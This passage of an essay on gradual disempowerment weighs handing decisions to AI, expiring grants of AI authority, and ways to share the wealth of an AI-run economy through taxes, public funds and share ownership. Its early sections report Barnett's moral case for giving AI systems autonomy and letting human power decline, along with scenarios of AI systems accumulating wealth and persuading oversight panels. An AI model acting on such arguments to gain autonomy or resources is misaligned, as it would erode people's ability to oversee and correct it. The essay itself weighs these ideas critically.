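In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that keeping humans in charge could be a grave mistake, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. Davidson compares humans making decisions in a world with such AI to a ten-year-old making big decisions, and thinks that handing decisions to AI could increase people's effective control, because they would get more of what they want. Davidson also thinks that giving each person an AI to represent their political interests could fix many of the problems of overseeing a state run by AI.

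A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* disagreed in the comments on Mowshowitz's essay *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, saying that even perfectly loyal representatives might not solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. Suppose several cities are in an arms race and each has a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might race to make threats they can't take back. The co-author wasn't sure which would happen, and thought much depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

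The co-author's other example was a forest of monkeys, some of whom have loyal human representatives. Humans in the nearby city keep bidding for the land. The representatives see what is happening, but they can't always earn money as freely as humans who work for themselves, so they become a small and weak group. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and the rent ruins them. The example assumes that many AI systems serve no human, which Davidson expects aligned AI and human owners to prevent. Another commenter thought the right kind of AI would solve the problem by acting as part of its user, like a prosthetic leg rather than a sedan chair carried by others.

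Davidson's argument is strong if people know that the AI is aligned, but METR's review of Anthropic suggests that nobody can yet establish that. It also matters whether people can take the decisions back. Suppose the city would gain 10 points from a permanent handover if its AI is aligned and lose 100 if it isn't, while with a handover that people can reverse it would gain 8 or lose 30. With these invented numbers, the permanent handover is better only if the AI is more than 97% likely to be aligned. Delegating a great deal for a limited time gets most of the benefit.

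Barnett goes further in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, defending a peaceful decline in human power. People would keep their rights and get richer while AI systems gradually gained most of the wealth and made most of the decisions. Similarly, many of Europe's landowning aristocrats prospered during the Industrial Revolution even as they lost their dominance. Barnett's main reason is moral. Parents expect their children to become independent and perhaps powerful, and most people would be horrified by a plan to engineer humans who existed only to serve their parents. If an AI has an equally rich mind, with preferences of its own, Barnett sees no reason to treat it differently because it runs on silicon. Barnett accepts that people should be cautious at first, but also thinks that legal freedoms would give AI systems less reason to rebel.

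A commenter asked where these AI systems would get their money. Workers overtook the aristocrats by earning wages, but AI systems would probably compete with so many copies of themselves that they would earn barely enough to cover their running costs. People would start with all the wealth and could keep it. Barnett answered that some AI systems would become independent by accident, because their developers failed to align them or their owner died. Others doubted that laws could protect people from far more capable beings, since chimpanzees could never have used a law to keep humans out of their forests. Barnett pointed out that each person already depends on the law for protection from everyone else, who together could easily overpower them. But people also need one another, and AI systems might not need people.

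AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and if they do, controlling them forever could be a great wrong. But handing over control by mistake might be impossible to undo, and people can extend an AI system's freedoms in stages as they learn more. Mowshowitz has read many proposals for letting AI take over peacefully and has yet to see one that he thinks has much chance of avoiding human extinction.

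### Authority that expires

People could give AI systems authority that ends on a fixed date unless people renew it. After 1689, the English Parliament usually allowed the king to enforce military discipline for only about a year at a time, so a king who stopped calling Parliament would have lost legal control of his army. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. By contrast, Congress's 2001 law authorising force against those behind the September 11 attacks has no end date. Presidents used it for more than twenty years, including against groups that didn't exist when it passed.

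An agent with an expiry date has to stop unless people decide to keep it. Without an expiry date, a bad agent stays until somebody removes it, and the Habermolt users show how rarely that might happen. A lapse would be harmless for the nurse's representative, because her vote would return to her. For the food agents, it would amount to a shutdown, so the city would have to vote months before the date and have its fallback ready.

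Renewal can become a formality. Parliament still renews the law behind Britain's armed forces, and few people notice. Reviewing 20 AI mandates a year, at ten minutes each, would take every adult in the port city more than three hours, and many would click "renew" without reading. Residents could renew only their own representatives' mandates and leave those of shared systems, such as the food agents, to panels chosen by lot. The renewal dates could be spread over the year.

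A panel would be especially open to persuasion by an AI, since its members would have agreed to listen. The food agent therefore shouldn't be the only one to present its record. The panel could also hear from a rival supplier and from inspectors who had opened the grain store, with the same limits on length and speed for every AI. An expiry date on an AI's authority would also help when the AI outlives its owner. The AI's authority to spend the dead owner's money would end on the next renewal date unless a living person agreed to take responsibility for the AI.

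## Sharing the wealth of an AI-run economy

The nurse in the port city earns $60,000 a year. Her savings of $50,000 bring in 4%, and the city pays her $1,000 in benefits. Her income, like anyone's, is

income = wages + (rate of return × capital) + transfers,

which for her comes to $60,000 + $2,000 + $1,000. If agents take over nursing and nobody hires her for anything else, she is left with $3,000 a year. To replace her wages with investment income, she would need another $1.5 million.

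If machines that build machines pushed returns up to 20%, she would need only another $300,000. But a higher return doesn't help people without savings. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which aren't used to make chips or robots.

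The city could raise the nurse's benefits, but it would need a new source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2025) warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that AI may gradually erode the two main things governments tax, people's wages and spending.

Wages might not fall to zero. While production needs people, extra capital makes each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable. Trammell and Patel point out that a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that machines have so far been a poor substitute for labour in the US economy. If some important work still needed people, labour's share of income could rise. But if robots can do the work instead, extra capital stays useful, and the share of income that goes to owners moves towards 100%.

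Workers' share of the economy can also collapse without wages falling. Suppose wages total $10 trillion in a $20 trillion economy. If the economy grows tenfold and total wages stay the same, workers' share drops from 50% to 5%.

Once nearly all income comes from capital, incomes become as unequal as ownership. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

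### What a fair share would be

How much the nurse should receive depends on what makes a share fair. People in this debate use at least four standards of fairness, often without naming them.

| Standard | Within the port city | Between countries | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Everyone gets the same amount | A country with no AI companies gets as much per person as one with many | The same money buys a worse life for someone who is seriously ill |
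| Need | People who are ill, disabled or raising children get more | Most of the money goes to the poorest countries | Somebody has to judge who needs what |
| Contribution | People get more if they built the AI, paid for it or wrote what it learned from | Writers and taxpayers abroad have a claim too | Nobody can measure one person's part |
| Consent | Owners keep what they got through fair exchange | Countries owe each other only what they agreed to | The first owners may not have got it fairly |

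In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund. He based his case on people's contribution to AI, which he said rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", according to his office's announcement (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The fund would pay only Americans, although by the same argument a Kenyan novelist whose books helped train a model also has a claim on it.

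The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of consent in 1974. He held that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, or received in a voluntary exchange from someone entitled to it. The AI companies' claim is open to dispute even by this standard, which seems to favour them, because millions of people never agreed to let anyone train AI on their writing.

The choice between standards matters most across borders. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of workers who became much more productive with imported machines. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can replace the workers. Natural resources wouldn't make up for the lost growth, since they earn only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners often own them.

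Today's AI profits would give each person little if they were split equally among everyone on Earth. Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, had a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion in late 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. At that rate it would earn about $261 billion in a year, or $32 per person. For someone living on $3 a day, that is less than eleven days' income. Split among Americans alone, the money would come to nearly $770 each.

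People can combine several standards. The port city could pay for food, housing and medical care according to need, then give everyone an equal dividend, and let owners keep the rest. Need has to come first if people are to keep basic control, because people who lack food can't wait for others to settle who wrote the training data.

### Whether owning capital would be enough

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would keep the income of an AI-run economy because they would own the capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, people could make more systems so quickly that competition might push wages down to the cost of running the systems. If wages somehow stayed higher, people could tax them at more than 50%. Davidson accepts that most of this income would go to a small number of people.

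The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. In the hopeful view, people become rentiers, who live off what they own and contribute little or nothing. Millidge accepts that this could happen, but argues that owners can lose their share when an economy changes fast. Suppose the nurse has put her savings into the company that runs the port's cranes. If agents design a floating dock that makes cranes worthless, she will still own all her shares, but they will pay her nothing.

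She could spread the risk with an index fund, which buys a slice of every large listed company. Kulveit doubts that such a fund could keep up with an economy going through a radical transition. One reason is that new companies often grow fastest before they list on a stock exchange. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of corporate capital in the US rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A commenter replied that the same rules would shut out most AI systems too, and Davidson concluded that the rules favour the few people allowed to invest.

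This barrier may soon fall. Cameron (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that public share offerings by OpenAI and Anthropic were drawing closer in October. But those offerings wouldn't give the nurse a stake in whichever private company comes next.

Owners may also lack control over what they own, just as the British King does not control the taxes that officials still collect in his name. If the AI managers of the nurse's company always found a good reason to reinvest its profits, she could be rich on paper for the rest of her life and never receive a payment.

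For now the law supports Davidson, because an AI agent can't own assets or sign contracts, so a person has to hold the bank account. Xu would change this by letting agents keep what they earn and pay for their own computing power and electricity entirely from their earnings. A country that adopted the idea would create owners who never retire and may never spend anything on human goods.

### How people can get richer and still lose their share

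Suppose people hold 90% of all capital and other owners hold 10%. Both earn 10% a year. People spend the equivalent of 7% of their capital each year on food, houses and holidays, so their capital grows by 3%. The others reinvest everything, and theirs grows by 10%. The two holdings are equal after *t* years, when

90 × 1.03ᵗ = 10 × 1.10ᵗ,

which gives *t* = ln 9 / ln(1.10/1.03) ≈ 33 years.

| Year | People's capital | Others' capital | People's share |
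|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 121 | 26 | 82% |
| 20 | 163 | 67 | 71% |
| 33 | 239 | 232 | 51% |
| 50 | 395 | 1,174 | 25% |
| 100 | 1,730 | 137,806 | 1.2% |

After 33 years people would be about 2.7 times as rich as at the start, so they would have little reason to feel anything had gone wrong. Their falling share of total wealth would start to hurt when both sides wanted something nobody could make more of, such as land. If the price of land rose in line with total wealth, in year 50 people could afford only 28% as much land as at the start, even though their capital had more than quadrupled.

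The outcome depends heavily on how much people spend. If they spent the equivalent of 2% of their capital a year instead of 7%, the others would need about 120 years to catch up. The gap in saving also weakens the strategy-stealing assumption.

The other owners in this example could be AI systems or a few human families who save nearly everything. Trammell and Patel expect the families. They argue that the economy would eventually belong to people who start out richest, are most patient, take the right amount of risk and stop their heirs from spending the money. In the past, a family fortune usually ended when somebody wasted it, but that person's grandchildren could still earn a living. Without wages, a family that spent its capital would almost certainly never recover.

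A yearly tax on the others' capital could stop people's share from falling if people reinvested what they received. In this example, the rate would have to be 7% times the share people want to keep. Holding their share at 90% would take a tax of 6.3% of the others' capital, or 63% of its earnings. Holding it at half would take 3.5%. People who thought half was enough could wait and tax less, but by then they would be trying to tax others who were as rich as they were.

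### Taxes on AI and on capital

Korinek and Lockwood divide the problem into two stages. In the first, AI replaces workers but people still do most of the consuming, so governments can tax consumption. Suppose a city taxes spending at 25% and shares the money equally between two residents, one who spends $400,000 a year and one who spends $40,000. They pay $100,000 and $10,000 in tax, and each gets back $55,000, so the poorer resident ends up $45,000 better off. Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax like this doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend their money now or later.

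But a consumption tax collects nothing from an owner who never spends. In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, self-running AI systems produce most of the value and absorb more and more of the resources themselves, so taxing human consumption may raise too little. They treat a tax on the systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding when to cut down a forest. If the city leaves $100 with a system that grows by 10% a year, it can collect $673 in twenty years. To a city that discounts the future at 3% a year, that is worth $372 today, so it should wait. At 12%, it is worth only $70, and the city should take the $100 now. Waiting also carries a large risk, because the calculation assumes that the system will still pay when asked after growing nearly sevenfold.

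*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) advises governments to distinguish between services that people consume and investment in productive capital when they set taxes. The port city could tax an AI tutor's lessons but not the robots that build other robots, because taxing those robots would slow growth. Anthropic has suggested that taxes on AI consumption could help pay to retrain workers.

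Trammell and Patel think that limiting inequality would take a tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth. They accept that this tax would slow growth. It would also be hard to collect, because investors could put their money in countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If all new investment went to the other country, the capital there would double in about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Robot factories could also move to places with few or no workers. Large countries could agree on a common tax, but any that refused might attract enough capital to outgrow the rest combined.

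Land is easier to tax because it can't move, but a tax can't take more than land earns. As long as land and other resources earn only 5% of income, taxing them can't do much about inequality. Taxing large inheritances looks more promising. About half of what people leave behind is money they simply had not spent when they died, so taxing inheritances would discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive.

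It also isn't clear who would end up paying these taxes. Replying to Trammell and Patel, the economist Brian Albrecht says their argument conflates this question with several others (Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). If the city taxed its food agents and their owners raised the price of bread, the nurse would be paying for part of her own benefits.

### Cash dividends and public funds

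Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a permanent fund since 1982. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties to go into the fund and forbids the legislature to spend the principal. Anyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intends to stay can claim the dividend without knowing anything about oil or investment.

The dividend has much weaker protection than the fund. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it, which cut the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend must compete for money in the budget like any other spending. Alaskans lost half of a popular payment even though they still had every democratic right and 83% of voters had opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for the government in a 1999 vote. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as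 the first one, but worth less than a third as much after inflation.

Norway's fund is much larger but pays nothing directly to citizens. It holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, all of it invested abroad. Under a rule that politicians adopted in 2001, the government spends only about as much as the fund is expected to earn, currently estimated at 3% a year after inflation. That is roughly $10,000 per person a year, which goes into the ordinary budget. Parliament could change the rule by a simple majority, but governments have mostly kept to it.

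Norway also shows that a country with no AI industry of its own can own shares in AI companies abroad. Nvidia and Microsoft were among the fund's largest holdings in 2025. The port city could do the same, and so could a poor country if someone lent or gave it the money to start.

American proposals mostly target the AI companies. Under Sanders's bill, companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales would hand over half their stock to a fund, according to Fortune (2026). A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that harm the public. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay every American more than $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend.

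That dividend would cost $350 billion a year. The shareholders who own the other half would normally receive the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, nearly three times Nvidia's annual profit. Several leading AI companies are still struggling to make a profit. The fund could instead sell some shares each year, but that would shrink the public's stake.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund that could invest in both AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper describes its ideas as exploratory and doesn't specify where the money should come from. OpenAI's Altman has elsewhere suggested taking 2.5% of large companies' market value each year in shares, as Gardels explains in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. A fund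 that never sold these shares would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 27. In the earlier example, a 2.5% levy on the other owners would keep people's share from falling below about 36%.

Governments and companies have discussed smaller schemes. OpenAI has reportedly talked about giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At the company's June valuation of $850 billion, this would be worth a one-time sum of about $125 per American. President Trump said of such ideas that "the public will become very rich". He had ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but none existed by June 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News. There was also no legal mechanism for giving Americans equity in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants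 50%*).

The public seems willing to go further. In a July survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

Cameron argues, with some justification, that AI companies are too unlike the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds for the comparison to work. The oil deposits existed before any company arrived and couldn't be moved abroad. An AI company depends on new investment every year, and investors who expected to lose half their shares might build the next one in another country. A small yearly levy would deter them less than a sudden transfer of half the stock, and buying shares at the market price, as Norway does, wouldn't deter them.

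### Pledges from companies and grants of computing power

A company can also promise in advance to share its profits if they ever become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in 2020 and called it a "windfall clause". Suppose a company pledges 20% of any profit above 1% of world output. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the threshold would be about $1.2 trillion. Nvidia would owe nothing, since its profit is less than a quarter of that. A company with a profit of $2.2 trillion would owe $200 billion, or about $24 for each person on Earth. Such a pledge costs almost nothing while the windfall is unlikely, which makes companies more willing to sign.

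OpenAI has already tried something similar. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. When the company restructured in October 2025, it removed the caps and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead. That stake may be worth more than the returns the nonprofit was promised, but the public's only say in the exchange was a review by two state attorneys general.

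Direct donations have been much smaller. In June, Anthropic committed $200 million but gave few details at first, according to Fortune (2026). Divided among the US population, it would come to about 60 cents per person.

Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. If the port city did this, the nurse could run her own AI representative or rent her allowance to a factory. But if total computing power doubled every year and her allowance stayed fixed, her share of the total would fall to about a thousandth of its original size after ten years. To keep her share, she would need to own a percentage of the total instead of a number of hours. An allowance that works only on one company's machines is a voucher that the company could cancel at any time.

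Both of these proposals ask more of recipients than cash does, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Who can end it | What recipients must understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax paid out as cash | AI companies, other owners or their customers | Whoever the law names | The legislature, or owners who move away | How much should arrive, and when |
| Dividend from a public fund | Whoever gave the fund its assets | Residents or citizens | The legislature, and sometimes a governor | Why the amount changes from year to year |
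| Public fund that pays into the budget | The same | People who use public services | The legislature | What the budget buys |
| Company pledge | Shareholders, if profits are large enough | Whoever the pledge names | Usually the company, unless a court can enforce it | How the company counts its profits |
| Grant of computing power | Data centre owners or taxpayers | Each resident | Whoever runs the machines | What computing is worth and how to use or rent it |
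| Shares in each person's name | Existing shareholders or taxpayers | Each resident | A government that takes property, or the resident by selling | What the shares are worth and how to vote them |

### Whether a payment gives people power

A payment can keep a nurse comfortable without giving her any control. One test is whether it would help her change a decision she disagreed with. If her council voted to double the number of patrol drones, a monthly cheque would let her buy posters and pay a lawyer to oppose the decision. But if she depended on the council for the cheque, she might hesitate to spend it on opposing them.

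Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests "mechanisms such as universal basic income" if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" through federal cheques. Either could provide a good deal of support, but would leave the federal government as the only payer.

Trammell and Patel think people can keep power after their labour is no longer needed. They suggest that real power may come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy things, and that AI may give many people the second kind, for instance by making biological weapons easier to engineer. They hope for a system in which people have enough destructive power to demand a say but not enough to devastate the world. People started going to the gym once their jobs stopped keeping them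 fit, and Trammell and Patel think people could similarly find new ways to stay powerful. But a constitution that relies on the ability to destroy is dangerous. One resident in a million who carried out the threat could ruin the city, and a council with patrol drones would have good reason to disarm the rest.

Their other, better suggestion is that governments redistribute capital itself and not only the income from it, because owners can vote on what a company does. A resident who holds shares in the food company can help replace its directors. In practice, individual investors in the US vote only about 30% of their shares. AI representatives could vote the rest, though they would have the same weaknesses here as elsewhere.

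A public fund that owns shares also has votes, and someone must decide how to cast them. Under Sanders's bill, seven people would control half the votes in the country's largest AI companies. They could make a company slow down or withdraw a dangerous product, a power the public would not get from dividends alone. But if the president and a Senate majority agreed, they might choose most of the seven, and an ordinary resident would have no more influence over the votes than over those politicians. The fund could instead hold its shares on behalf of residents and let each of them direct a portion of the votes.

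Ownership can also make people less willing to use their power. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. If every household's dividend came from the food company's profits, shutting down its agents for a safety check would cost every household money. Norway faced a version of this problem in November 2025, when its parliament suspended the sovereign wealth fund's ethical rules on selling shares, partly because they might have forced the fund to sell its stakes in some of the biggest American technology companies. A fund that owned a little of everything, as Norway's nearly does, would at least lose less when one company had to stop.

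### Which payments are hardest to take away

A company's pledge is probably the easiest to revoke, followed by a payment that the legislature has to approve every year. A constitution gives more protection, but only to what it names. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. To protect their payments, residents of the port city would have to write them into the constitution, with a formula that adjusts for rising prices.

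Shares in each person's own name are harder still to take, because most governments must pay compensation when they seize property. But people can lose their shares by selling them. From 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A nurse who had just lost her job would also be tempted to sell her shares.

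In 1971 the US Congress settled land claims in Alaska partly by giving Alaska Natives shares in new regional and village corporations, which received about 44 million acres of land. Shareholders could vote and collect dividends but couldn't sell their shares. The ban on sales was due to end in 1991, but Congress extended it until a corporation's own shareholders vote to lift it. More than fifty years after the settlement, Alaska Natives still own the corporations. Of all these designs, this one comes closest to giving people both an income and a say that nobody can easily buy from them. Its drawback is that people who badly need money can't sell their shares to get it.

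Sharing the wealth could start with the investment accounts that already give people some capital. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which has the same title as Amodei's essay, proposes opening these accounts to more people and allowing the accounts to hold stakes in AI companies. They can currently hold only index funds.

It also helps to have several payers. Suppose the nurse has three sources of income, each with a 2% chance of being cancelled in any year. Over twenty years she has about a 33% chance of losing each one, but only about a 4% chance of losing all three if the risks are independent. If the same council can cancel all three at once, she is no safer than with one. A dividend from the city, shares that a foreign court protects and a home she owns outright would be much harder to take away together. The home, which earned her nothing in a boom, would still give her somewhere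 to live if the payments stopped.

All these rights need somebody to enforce them. If the council, the courts and the patrol drones all ignored the nurse's claim, the wording of her share certificate wouldn't help her. She will find it easiest to secure that claim while the hospital still needs her.
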